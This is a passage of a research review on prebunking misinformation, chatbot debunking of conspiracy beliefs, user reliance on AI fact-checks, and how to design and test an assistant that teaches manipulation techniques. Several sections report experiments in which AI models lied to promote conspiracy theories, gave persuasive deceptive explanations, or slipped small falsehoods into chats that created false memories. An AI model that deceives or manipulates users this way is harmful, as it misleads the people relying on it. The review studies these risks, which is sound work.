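The results on Instagram look far better. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation to 375,597 users aged 18 to 34 in the United Kingdom. Between one and ten days later, they ran a poll asking which of two techniques an invented headline used. Of the people who had watched at least half of the advertisement, 59.6% chose the right answer, fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%.

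This test also measured technique recognition, using one headline, and did not ask whether the headline was true. It included a measure of behaviour, a link users could click to learn more about prebunking. Viewers of the video clicked the link 0.31% of the times the poll appeared, compared with 0.11% for the control group.

The main problem is that the groups were not comparable. Only about 12% of the people who saw the advertisement watched enough of it to count as viewers. The control group came from users born in three particular months, whether or not they would have watched such a video. People who choose to watch a video about manipulation may already be better at recognising it and more likely to click on a link about it. Only about 1% of the viewers answered the poll, and an even smaller share of the control group did.

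The five-month result is therefore less impressive than it seems. The effect didn't shrink at all, which is surprising because a similar video in the survey experiments lost its clear effect within two weeks unless people took a test. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that people may remember a lesson on a single technique unusually well. But the groups may already have differed, and that difference would not fade. The follow-up poll may also have reached different people.

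Only 38% of the control group answered correctly, which is odd because guessing between two answers would give 50%. Most chose "false dilemma", perhaps because they didn't know what it meant. Viewers may have done better mainly because the video made the idea of fearmongering familiar.

### Election videos in 12 countries

Before the 2024 elections to the European Parliament, Google and its partners ran a prebunking campaign that reached more than 120 million YouTube users. The three videos covered scapegoating, taking information out of context, and discrediting opponents through personal attacks. Google's polls on YouTube found an average improvement of 1.53%. According to *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe*, a report by Moonshot, one of the organisers, over a million people visited the campaign's web page for more material, which is less than 1% of those reached.

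Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, tested the same videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over. The videos came from a real campaign, but the study was an online survey experiment in which people answered straight after watching. They rated how manipulative posts were, named the technique in each and said whether they would share it. The study did not measure judgements of truth, actual sharing or how long the effects lasted.

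After watching the 50-second versions, people rated manipulative posts as slightly more manipulative (by 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations), and their ratings of neutral posts did not change significantly. By that measure, they became a little more discerning without becoming more suspicious.

Results on the technique question were less reassuring. People more often named the right technique in manipulative posts, by 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations, but also more often saw a technique in neutral posts, by 0.13 to 0.20. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar terms in the answer options may have confused people, or that people may have applied the new labels too widely. Some neutral posts were as plain as "Economists explain how recessions occur", so true posts written in emotional language might cause more of these mistakes.

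The study also reports gains of 0.20 to 0.38 in what it calls "technique discernment", but its formula doesn't measure discernment. It subtracts the percentage of correct answers on neutral posts from the percentage on manipulative ones. For scapegoating, these averaged 44.45% and 52.87%, and the reported score was 8.49. Someone who got everything right would score 0 (100 − 100), while someone who saw scapegoating in every post would score 100 (100 − 0). The score rises when people become readier to see manipulation anywhere, which is response bias. The separate results for manipulative and neutral posts suggest that people improved somewhat, but by less than these scores imply.

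People's sharing intentions show no sign of general distrust. All the videos made people more willing to share neutral posts, by 0.08 to 0.15 standard deviations. The longer scapegoating video also made them slightly more willing to share manipulative posts about scapegoats, so some of the effect may have been that people became more willing to share anything.

The survey took place about three months after the elections, and roughly 400 people remembered seeing the video they were shown, or another from the campaign. They were generally worse at judging the posts than people who had not seen one, but more confident. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and some people may have misremembered, so this doesn't show that the campaign did harm, but the survey also offers no evidence of a benefit lasting three months.

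## Do people learn the skill, lean on the assistant, or stop trusting it?

In a month-long study, 67 people judged news much better while a chatbot was helping them but did not learn to do it alone. When they judged new items right after using the chatbot, they did worse in the last session than in the first. Because the study had no control group, it is stronger evidence that people failed to learn than that the chatbot made their judgment worse. Other experiments suggest that an assistant's manner affects how much people trust it, and that a warning about AI can lower trust without protecting people from a misleading article.

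### Correcting a belief and teaching a skill

Much of the hope for chatbots as teachers comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes on average. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

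In the first experiment, belief in the chosen theory fell 16.8 points more than in the control group on a 0-to-100 scale. In the second, it fell 12.3 points more. When people in the first experiment answered again two months later, their belief had not recovered.

After those figures were published, the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern because of inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the public data, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the average reduction was still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

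These conversations were debunking, since people already believed the theories. The same approach may also work earlier. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that chatbots can counter such theories while they are still emerging.

A person can give up a false belief without getting better at judging claims. Suppose someone thinks the moon landings were faked because the flag seems to wave, and a chatbot explains that a rod along the top held it out. The person may drop the theory for good, but that explanation won't help them judge a rumour about vaccines. To learn a skill, they would need to take a general method from the conversation, such as looking for an ordinary explanation of an odd detail, and remember to use it on the next claim.

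These conversations seem to work mainly by giving people facts about the particular theory. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversations with 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted in most of them. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) report in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* that the effect disappeared when the model had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

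In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, average belief in 15 popular conspiracy theories also fell by about 3 points, and most of that fall remained after two months. This suggests a broader effect, but all 15 theories were false, so people may just have become more doubtful about conspiracy theories in general. About 1% of participants had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and their belief in it did not fall significantly. That is reassuring about the model, but they were too few to show whether the conversations improved anyone's discernment.

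### A month of practice with a chatbot

Rani and colleagues tested directly whether this kind of conversation teaches a skill. They adapted the prompt from the conspiracy study and gave their GPT-4o chatbot access to Google search. Participants judged news photographs with captions, half real and half AI-generated. One fake described the World Economic Forum as a meeting where the very rich discuss how to exploit the financial system.

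People took part in three sessions, two weeks apart, each with three stages:

- They judged four items alone.
- They discussed the same four items with the chatbot, for up to nine rounds each, and judged them again.
- They judged four new items alone.

The chatbot tried to change people's minds when their first answer was wrong, and agreed and gave reasons when it was right. People changed their answer in 81% of the conversations that started with a wrong answer and kept it in 99% of those that started with a right one.

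With the chatbot's help, people's accuracy was higher than in their first answers to the same items by 22.4 percentage points in the first session, 15.3 in the second and 26.1 in the third. Although the gain was largest in the third session, people started that session about 7 points lower than the first and finished it roughly 3 points lower.

The next table shows how accuracy without the chatbot changed from the first session to the last, four weeks later. The figures for fake and real items come from the average trend across the three sessions.

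| Test without the chatbot | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before the conversation | −6.8 (not significant) |
| After the conversation, new items | −15.3 |
| After the conversation, fake items only | About −26 |
| After the conversation, real items only | About −3 (not significant) |

The first row is the best test of lasting learning, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so any improvement was probably small if the items were equally hard each time.

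The decline after the conversation looks like the opposite of general distrust. People recognised real items about as well as before but accepted more fakes. For example, if their hit rate stayed at 0.70 while their false alarm rate rose from 0.30 to 0.56, d' would fall from 1.05 to 0.37 and c from 0 to −0.34, meaning they had become less strict.

### Did the chatbot make people worse?

Rani and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of dependence. People may have stopped looking closely at suspicious items because they expected the chatbot to do it. One participant wrote that the chatbot had checked sources for them, "so I was fairly passive in this process". Phrases signaling agreement with the chatbot also became more common in people's messages, rising from 20.9% to 28.5%.

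The study cannot establish that explanation because, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, it had no control group. People who judged the same items for a month without AI might also have got worse, from boredom or because the later items were harder. The three sessions used only 49 items in total, and each person judged just two fakes at each stage. Of the 105 recruits, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, and those who remained may not be typical.

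Accuracy fell by 3.5 points per session before the conversation and 7.7 points after it, each with a standard error of 2.2. If the two estimates are independent, the 4.2-point gap has a standard error of about 3.1 and could easily be due to chance. The sharper decline after the conversation therefore doesn't rule out harder items or boredom, even though those should also affect the test before it.

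The study's design also encouraged reliance. Before it began, Rani and colleagues removed six of their 55 original items because the chatbot had judged them wrongly. Agreeing with the chatbot was therefore nearly always right, and participants had little reason to keep checking its answers. The results don't show how people would have reacted to its mistakes.

The chatbot mainly tried to lead people to the right answer rather than teach them, so its failure to build a skill does not show that a chatbot giving lessons would fail. Rani and colleagues compared conversations to find better ways to talk to people. On fake items, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation but higher accuracy afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). Questions about people's confidence were associated with lower accuracy afterwards (−0.42).

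These correlations are weak grounds for designing a lesson. The researchers examined around 20 conversational strategies, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Guiding questions also correlated more strongly (0.46) with accuracy *before* the conversation. Perhaps the chatbot asked more of these questions when people already reasoned well, so the questions may not have taught them anything.

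People's own reports are also weak evidence of whether they learned the skill. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as "progressive learners", who started out sceptical of the chatbot and later said it had taught them something. One described learning to compare several sources, which is sensible, but the participants as a group were no better at judging news on their own.

### Wrong and uncertain verdicts

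People may accept an assistant's wrong answers or reject its right ones, so a test of trust needs both kinds of answer.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 3.5 about 20 true and 20 false political headlines, then showed its replies to some of their 2,159 US participants. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

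The table compares belief among people who always saw ChatGPT's replies with belief in a control group. A dash means the change was not significant.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | – |
| True | Unsure | 13 | – |
| True | False | 4 | −12.75 |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.12 |
| False | False | 18 | – |

Overall, the replies did not significantly change discernment, measured as the gap between belief in true and false headlines. The estimated change was −4.5 points, with an interval from −10.0 to +0.9. Most of that came from two kinds of reply. Wrong verdicts on 4 of the 20 true headlines lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points, and uncertain verdicts on 2 of the 20 false headlines raised average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points.

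The effect of an uncertain verdict is more surprising than the harm done by a wrong one. ChatGPT's uncertain replies often included phrases such as "It is possible that", which some people may have taken as mild support. Uncertainty was also a fairly good sign of truth in this experiment, because 13 of the 15 headlines with an uncertain verdict were true. ChatGPT was uncertain about 65% of true headlines and 10% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 6.5. Someone who noticed that ChatGPT usually called false stories false could reasonably have believed the uncertain ones more, although this would have misled them about two headlines.

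Fact-checks written by people widened the gap by 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines. But the human and AI fact-checks differed in more than who wrote them. The human ones all gave a clear and correct verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the human fact-check data about a year later, so they did not assign people to the human and AI versions at the same time.

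ChatGPT 3.5 is now a very old model, and it answered without searching the web, so it did especially badly on recent true stories. DeVerna and colleagues call this the "breaking news problem". The GPT-4o system in the month-long study could search, and it classified 49 of its 55 original items correctly. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often an assistant misleads people today, but it is still useful evidence of what people do when an assistant is wrong.

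People do not follow every verdict, however. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) found that people's existing beliefs affected how they responded to an automated fact-checker, though less so when they were told it was 97% accurate. Those beliefs also affected how reliable people thought the system was after it corrected them. Someone could therefore lose trust in an accurate assistant just because it disagreed with them.

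### Persuasive answers that are false

More capable models do not solve the problem if people find their false answers just as convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an early experiment with 1,192 participants in which deceptive AI explanations were more persuasive than honest ones.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 3,996 Americans. Each person discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

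The models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and they were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. People who had talked to a model that promoted the theory rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than people whose model had argued against it. Large changes of belief were more common when the model argued against the theory. A later correction could undo the harm done by a model that promoted it.

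This is a harder test of trust than the month-long study, because the assistant sometimes promoted conspiracy theories. People's trust in it did not reliably indicate when it was doing so. The best protection came from the model. Instructing it to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

An assistant can also mislead people without anyone telling it to lie, and a friendly manner may make this worse. In Liao and Sundar's experiment in *Chat but Verify*, 477 people asked what they believed was a new AI assistant a health question. All of them got a wrong answer, written in either a more or a less conversational style. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one answer suggested ginger could treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

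People found the more conversational version more credible, although its style was no evidence about whether ginger treats cancer. Liao and Sundar suggest that a conversational style suppresses the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement.

The researchers also tried different ways of encouraging people to check the answer. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A second group had to click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer before they could continue, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth saw neither the icon nor the button. Trust fell among people who clicked the button, but not among those who saw only the icon. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it.

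People who chose to click may already have been suspicious, so the required button is the fairer test. But the results can't show whether clicking helped people weigh the evidence or just made them doubt the assistant, because every answer in the experiment was false.

### Warning people about AI

Another possible remedy is to prebunk the assistant by telling people in advance why AI systems make mistakes. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested this in two experiments with 1,223 people in total. The misleading material was an AI-written article, so the results don't cover live conversation.

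In the first experiment, most participants read a one-sided article ChatGPT had written in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a 174-word warning that AI systems can repeat biases in their training data and cannot tell accurate information from inaccurate when they write. Others first read a passage praising AI, and others saw ChatGPT's own short disclaimer after the article. A control group read about a retiring radio host instead of the article.

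Afterwards, people rated how much they trusted AI-generated information in general and how much they agreed with certain claims, such as the claim that lower taxes on companies and high earners would benefit all of society. The longer warning lowered general trust by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, judging by the published test statistic, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on people's reasoning. The disclaimer and the praise had no significant effect on either measure.

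One reason may be that people weren't relying on the source to begin with. The article influenced them whether its label named ChatGPT or a human author. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the conversations worked whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI. If people respond mainly to the arguments, a warning about who wrote them may change their opinion of AI without helping them find the errors.

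In the second experiment, Spearing and colleagues added a debunking, which corrected the article's content after people had read it. The debunking reduced the article's influence, and the warning and debunking together eliminated it. The warning may therefore be useful as a supplement to debunking, even though it did not protect people by itself.

Losing general trust could be harmful, but the experiments don't show how harmful, because they included no accurate AI-written article on the same subject that people could have wrongly rejected. The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* reports that in another study, labels identifying content as AI-generated sometimes made misinformation more credible and lowered trust in correct scientific information. That would be worse than general distrust, which would at least lower belief in misinformation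 too.

### When the teacher is also a source

An assistant that teaches people about manipulation relies on their trust while teaching them to be careful about whom they trust. Suppose it gives a lesson on fake experts and later, in an answer about back pain, writes that "specialists recommend" a certain pillow. Someone who has learned the skill will ask who the specialists are and accept the advice if the assistant gives good evidence. Someone who leans on the assistant will buy the pillow without asking. Someone who has become generally distrustful will reject the advice even after seeing a sound clinical trial supporting it.

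The conspiracy study suggests that evidence from an AI may persuade even people who don't trust it much. Costello and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted generative AI, but those with very little trust in it still typically lowered their belief by about 10 points. A lesson on manipulation techniques might also work on people who distrust the AI if they can check its examples for themselves, but none of these studies tested that.

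Feedback is harder to check. In the exercises that improved judgement in earlier games, researchers already knew which posts were true, but an assistant that comments on whatever a user brings will sometimes be wrong. If it misjudged items as often as Rani and colleagues' system did before they removed its mistakes, about one comment in nine would mislead the user. Calling a true but emotional post false would be especially harmful, because it would encourage users to treat emotion as proof of falsehood.

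People may remember even small errors from an AI assistant. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes an experiment in which a chatbot inserted minor falsehoods into conversations. Users formed more false memories and remembered less correct information. A mostly accurate lesson could therefore teach someone a false example along with a useful technique.

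It is also uncertain whether users would apply a lesson to the assistant that gave it. In *AI Watchdog*, only a warning during the conversation clearly helped users against a manipulative chatbot, which leaves them dependent on something else to warn them.

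## How should an assistant that teaches manipulation techniques be designed and tested?

An assistant that teaches people about manipulation should probably make its lessons optional, show true claims beside false ones, and let people judge a claim before it gives its own view. Most of the evidence for these choices comes from games, videos and written briefings, so researchers would still have to test them in a chatbot. The main danger is that a lesson only makes people more suspicious, because when falsehoods are rare, added suspicion leads people to reject many true claims for each false one.

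### What suspicion costs when falsehoods are rare

Suppose people see 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. This share is only illustrative, since it depends on what people read. At the rates from the signal-detection example, the control group would wrongly reject 190 true claims and believe 20 false ones. The distrustful group would reject 285 true claims and believe about 14 false ones, so it would reject 95 more true claims to avoid believing about 6 false ones. The group with a real gain in discernment would also believe about 6 fewer false claims, but would reject no more true claims than the control group.

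Distrust could still be worthwhile if believing a falsehood did much more harm than rejecting a truth. The break-even point is:

harm ratio = (share of true claims × fall in hit rate) ÷ (share of false claims × fall in false alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.95 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.116), or about 16. The next table shows how the result for the distrustful group changes as falsehoods become more common.

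| Share of claims that are false | Extra true claims rejected per 1,000 | Extra falsehoods stopped per 1,000 | Break-even harm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 6 | 16 |
| 20% | 80 | 23 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 50 | 58 | 0.9 |

If half of all claims are false, distrust helps slightly even when both kinds of error do equal harm. Believing some falsehoods is also more than 16 times as harmful as wrongly doubting a typical true claim. For example, believing that clay can replace insulin could kill someone, but wrongly doubting the length of a boat parade is harmless.

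Rejecting a true claim, such as a hurricane warning, can do as much harm as believing a false one, so one deadly falsehood doesn't justify making people suspicious of everything. Some extra strictness might be justified in a lesson on miracle cures for someone searching for one, but it would be much harder to justify in a general lesson for every user.

Minimising total mistakes is not a sensible goal either, because with 50 false claims in 1,000, a person who believed everything would make only 50 mistakes, compared with 210 in the control group. Designers therefore have to decide how much worse it is to believe a falsehood than to reject a truth, and they should state that judgement openly.

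### How well do chatbots handle falsehoods now?

An assistant that marks people's answers needs to judge the claims correctly. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes the method and results of a test that the US broadcaster NPR ran in July 2026 with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They tested six popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025.

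The researchers wrote two English questions about each narrative. One was neutral, and the other assumed the narrative was true, such as asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the chatbots' answers met this standard.

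Chatbots completely failed to challenge the propaganda narrative in 12 of 180 answers, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Roughly 30 other answers were muddled. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't express doubt until the sixth paragraph.

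Across four search engines, 18 of 120 first pages of results failed. A page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so one good link that few people would click was enough to pass. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links, though Google's mostly got the claims right. Google objected that many of the failed responses still gave useful context, and that people rarely ask such questions.

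These results look better than those of a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports a NewsGuard audit in which chatbots had become more likely to repeat falsehoods about breaking news. The two tests used different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much chatbots have improved.

Every narrative in the 2026 test was false, a weakness it shares with the early evaluations of *Bad News*, so a chatbot that denied every striking claim about a war would have got a perfect score. NPR and NewsGuard could check for this by adding questions about surprising events that did happen.

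Chatbots also seem to be weakest on the claims that technique-based lessons are meant for. Abu-Fadel describes separate research in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. An assistant should therefore be much more cautious when grading a user's judgement of a new rumour than of an old one.

### When should the assistant offer a lesson?

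The best evidence on timing supports giving lessons before a known event. In Linegar and colleagues' two experiments before the 2024 US election, prebunking reduced belief in predictable rumours, and some of the effect remained about a week later. In the experiment that used only articles, readers also became more confident in true facts about elections. That is a good sign, but it doesn't show whether they would also believe true reports of officials' mistakes.

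People's responses to lessons they didn't ask for suggest that an assistant should offer lessons on request. Many people barely used the election chatbot, and some left Guo and colleagues' study while reading the strategy briefings. A user who has asked how to spot bad health posts will probably pay more attention. However, the people who ask may already be the most careful.

An unprompted lesson could plausibly reach people who would not ask for one. It would also reach many people who rarely see falsehoods, and added suspicion would harm them the most. A one-sentence offer of a lesson seems safer. If someone asks whether a supplement helps with sleep, the assistant could answer the question and then offer to show how some sellers invent experts. The user can ignore the offer.

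### Techniques or facts, text or conversation?

If experts can predict a false claim, the evidence favours refuting it with facts, because people then know exactly what to doubt. Judging by the election trial, a plain article is also the better-supported format.

A person should still check an article written by a model, even if the model can write a persuasive one on its own. Linegar and colleagues compared fully automated articles with ones that people had reviewed and found no detectable difference in their effects. But readers' ratings of a rumour wouldn't reveal an error elsewhere in the article. For example, an article could turn readers against a false claim about voting machines while misinforming them about postal votes.

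Technique-based lessons make more sense for claims that nobody has predicted, but the evidence for them is weaker because the briefing that seemed to help with unfamiliar topics didn't significantly improve judgement on average. Such a lesson should include the decoupling instruction, a reminder of a sentence or two that a manipulation technique doesn't make a claim false. The clearest sign that this reminder protects belief in true claims comes from a language model rather than from people.

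The case for conversation is an inference from the fact that a text can't answer an unexpected question or respond to a person's reasoning. An assistant could start with a short text that experts have checked, then use the chat for questions and practice. This would also limit how much of the lesson the model improvises.

### Examples, practice and reminders

No experiment has isolated the effect of showing true examples, including some that use the technique, alongside false ones, so the case for doing this is also an inference.

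The proportion of true claims matters too. If half the practice claims are false, people may come to expect the same elsewhere and become too skeptical of a feed where only 5% of claims are false. But matching that 5% would mean one falsehood in every 20 examples, which gives people little practice at spotting them. A compromise could be to use more true claims than false ones and tell people that falsehoods are rarer outside the exercise. This might help, but a similar reassurance failed to protect belief in true statements in Hoes and colleagues' experiment.

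Practice with feedback has the best experimental support, though the evidence comes from games and headline exercises. We infer that the assistant should ask for the user's answer first, because a person who has already seen the verdict can't practise reaching one. The month-long chatbot study by Rani and colleagues offers only weak support for this. People were less accurate on fake items if the chatbot tended to give away the answer at the start (a correlation of −0.31). But the researchers measured that accuracy before each day's conversations, so the chatbot may just have been blunter with people who were already struggling.

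For practice, the assistant should use a bank of claims that people have already checked. When a user brings a new claim, the assistant could explain the evidence and how sure it is, instead of marking the answer right or wrong. Any correction should come at the start of the reply, not six paragraphs down, as in the Meta AI example.

Users also need a way to catch the assistant's mistakes. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if people ask them to look at the evidence and sources again. An assistant could teach this habit in its lessons. This advice is based on one expert's experience, and a second answer can also be wrong.

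Some experimental evidence supports reminders over time, since a short explanation helped people retain a video lesson on emotional language. Reminders could plausibly work in a chat too. A week after a lesson, an assistant could ask the user to judge one true claim and one false claim without help, then explain both answers. A reminder that used only false claims might renew people's suspicion more than their skill.

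### What do OpenAI's rules say about manipulation?

Several rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, would affect a lesson on manipulation. It forbids an assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or "selective emphasis". It also describes forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy, and OpenAI pledges not to allow anyone to use its models for large-scale manipulation.

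These rules fit well with teaching people to judge claims for themselves. To support users' independence, OpenAI tells the assistant to help them "build tools" instead of making decisions for them. On factual questions, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. It can explain that a theory has no evidence, but by default it should not try to persuade the user.

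The rules also give a reason to be careful with unprompted lessons. In one example, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI classes a reply that urges critical reflection on the nation's history as a violation, because it is heavy-handed and implies there is a correct approach. Someone who asked for help with a party invitation might also find an unrequested lesson on propaganda heavy-handed.

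However, developers who build products on OpenAI's models can override some defaults, including the one about objectivity. For example, they may make the assistant argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about this instruction. A campaign group might therefore be able to build a tutor that finds manipulation only in its opponents' messages, unless this broke OpenAI's separate rules against deception and manipulation.

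OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document, so the rules are not evidence of how ChatGPT behaves. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. NPR and NewsGuard had tested for this problem with their leading questions a month earlier.

It is unclear whether any widely used assistant offers prebunking lessons as a regular feature. Researchers built the election chatbot and Forty for experiments.

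### Who chooses the examples?

A lesson can be accurate and still be politically unfair. If every example of scapegoating comes from one party, people may learn to distrust that party rather than to recognise scapegoating, and an average c could hide this.

The simplest approach for a technique-based lesson is to take examples from both political sides, including true claims that use the technique. This doesn't require both sides to mislead equally often, because the lesson is about how a technique works, not who uses it most. Invented examples about clay or pillows avoid political disputes, but people may not apply what they learn from them to politics.

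Fact-based lessons can't be balanced in the same way, because they have to address the rumours that are spreading. The rumours in the election chatbot trial were far more popular with Republicans than with Democrats. Adding an equal number of obscure rumours popular with Democrats would look fair but waste people's time. A better safeguard is to choose rumours by one published rule, such as how many people have seen them.

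A lesson's effects may also differ between political groups. In the trial by Guo and colleagues, the full briefing widened the discernment gap by an estimated 0.58 points among people who leaned Republican and hardly at all among those who leaned Democratic, but the difference between parties was not significant. The Republican-leaning group also had more room to improve. Without a briefing, its gap on unfamiliar claims was 1.20, compared with 2.02 for the Democratic-leaning group.

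Taking techniques from a large collection of fact-checked claims, as Guo and colleagues did, reduces the influence of the designers' preferences, but fact-checkers still choose which claims to check. The results also varied by language. Emotional appeals appeared in 80% of the Arabic claims and 62% of the English ones, so a lesson that worked in English might need different examples in other languages.

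Governments have a conflict of interest, because they could present criticism of their own policies as manipulation. An AI company has one too when the lesson covers claims about AI. Designers could reduce the risk by publishing all the examples and having reviewers with different political views check them before release. Both steps are harder if the model invents new examples in each conversation, which is another reason to use a fixed bank.

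Published examples carry some risk of misuse. When Guo and colleagues gave a model their strategy data, simulated readers' average rating of how believable its falsehoods were rose slightly, from 2.68 to 2.94 out of 7. A few deliberately weak examples would probably help a propagandist much less than a detailed guide to which strategies to combine.

### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would randomly assign people to one of three groups of equal size:

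- a chatbot that teaches manipulation techniques and gives practice with feedback
- a text with the same explanations, examples and exercises
- a placebo chatbot that discusses an unrelated topic for about as long

Comparing a chatbot that teaches the lesson with one that doesn't would show whether the lesson works, and comparing the teaching chatbot with a written version of the lesson would show whether conversation adds anything. Researchers should include everyone they assigned in the analysis, even people who barely used the chatbot, because those who finish a lesson may be more careful to begin with.

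The test should use claims that are already circulating. Fact-checkers could verify a random sample of widely seen posts, then pair each false post with a true one on the same topic and from a similar kind of source. This takes a lot of work, since if 5% of posts are false, fact-checkers would have to check about 400 to find 20 false ones.

Researchers should leave manipulation techniques as common as they are in the sampled true and false posts. If both kinds of post were made to use them equally often, the techniques would be useless as clues and the test would hide a real benefit of the lesson. Researchers should also add a separate set of true posts that use the techniques heavily, to test whether people reject an honest warning because it is frightening.

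People would first answer "true" or "false" and then rate their confidence. The researchers could calculate d' and c from the true/false answers, and AUC from those answers and the confidence ratings together. They should also report the hit rate and false alarm rate, and calculate c separately for claims that favour each political side.

Before the trial, the researchers should set an equivalence bound, the largest change in belief in true claims that they would treat as negligible. Guo and colleagues allowed 0.3 standard deviations, which is hard to translate into a number of true claims rejected. A limit of 3 percentage points on the change in hit rate would be clearer. If 950 of 1,000 claims were true, it would allow at most about 29 extra rejections, compared with 95 in the pure-distrust example.

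The lesson would pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change in the hit rate fell within that limit. If individual hit rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 1,000 people, a lesson with no effect on the hit rate would pass about nine times in ten. A limit of 1 point would require nine times as many people. A trial with 1,000 people per group should also be able to detect a rise in d' of about 0.1, which is half the gain from paying people for correct answers in Sun and colleagues' preprint.

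Participants should take the test without the assistant, some after a week and others after a month. Each person should take only one of the two tests, because an early test can act as practice for a later one. If 60% of people dropped out before the one-month test, as in the largest booster experiment, the researchers would need to recruit 2,500 people per group for that test alone.

In a further test, researchers could let participants use the assistant again and have it make a few mistakes, such as calling a true claim false. Participants who had learned the skill should catch some of these mistakes and still accept most of its correct answers. The researchers would need to explain the mistakes to everyone afterwards.

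If d' rose and the hit rate stayed within the limit, the lesson would have improved judgement without an important loss of belief in true claims. If c rose while d' stayed the same and the hit rate fell by more than 3 points, the critics' worry about general distrust would be justified for chatbots too. If the text worked as well as the chatbot, developers could use the text instead.
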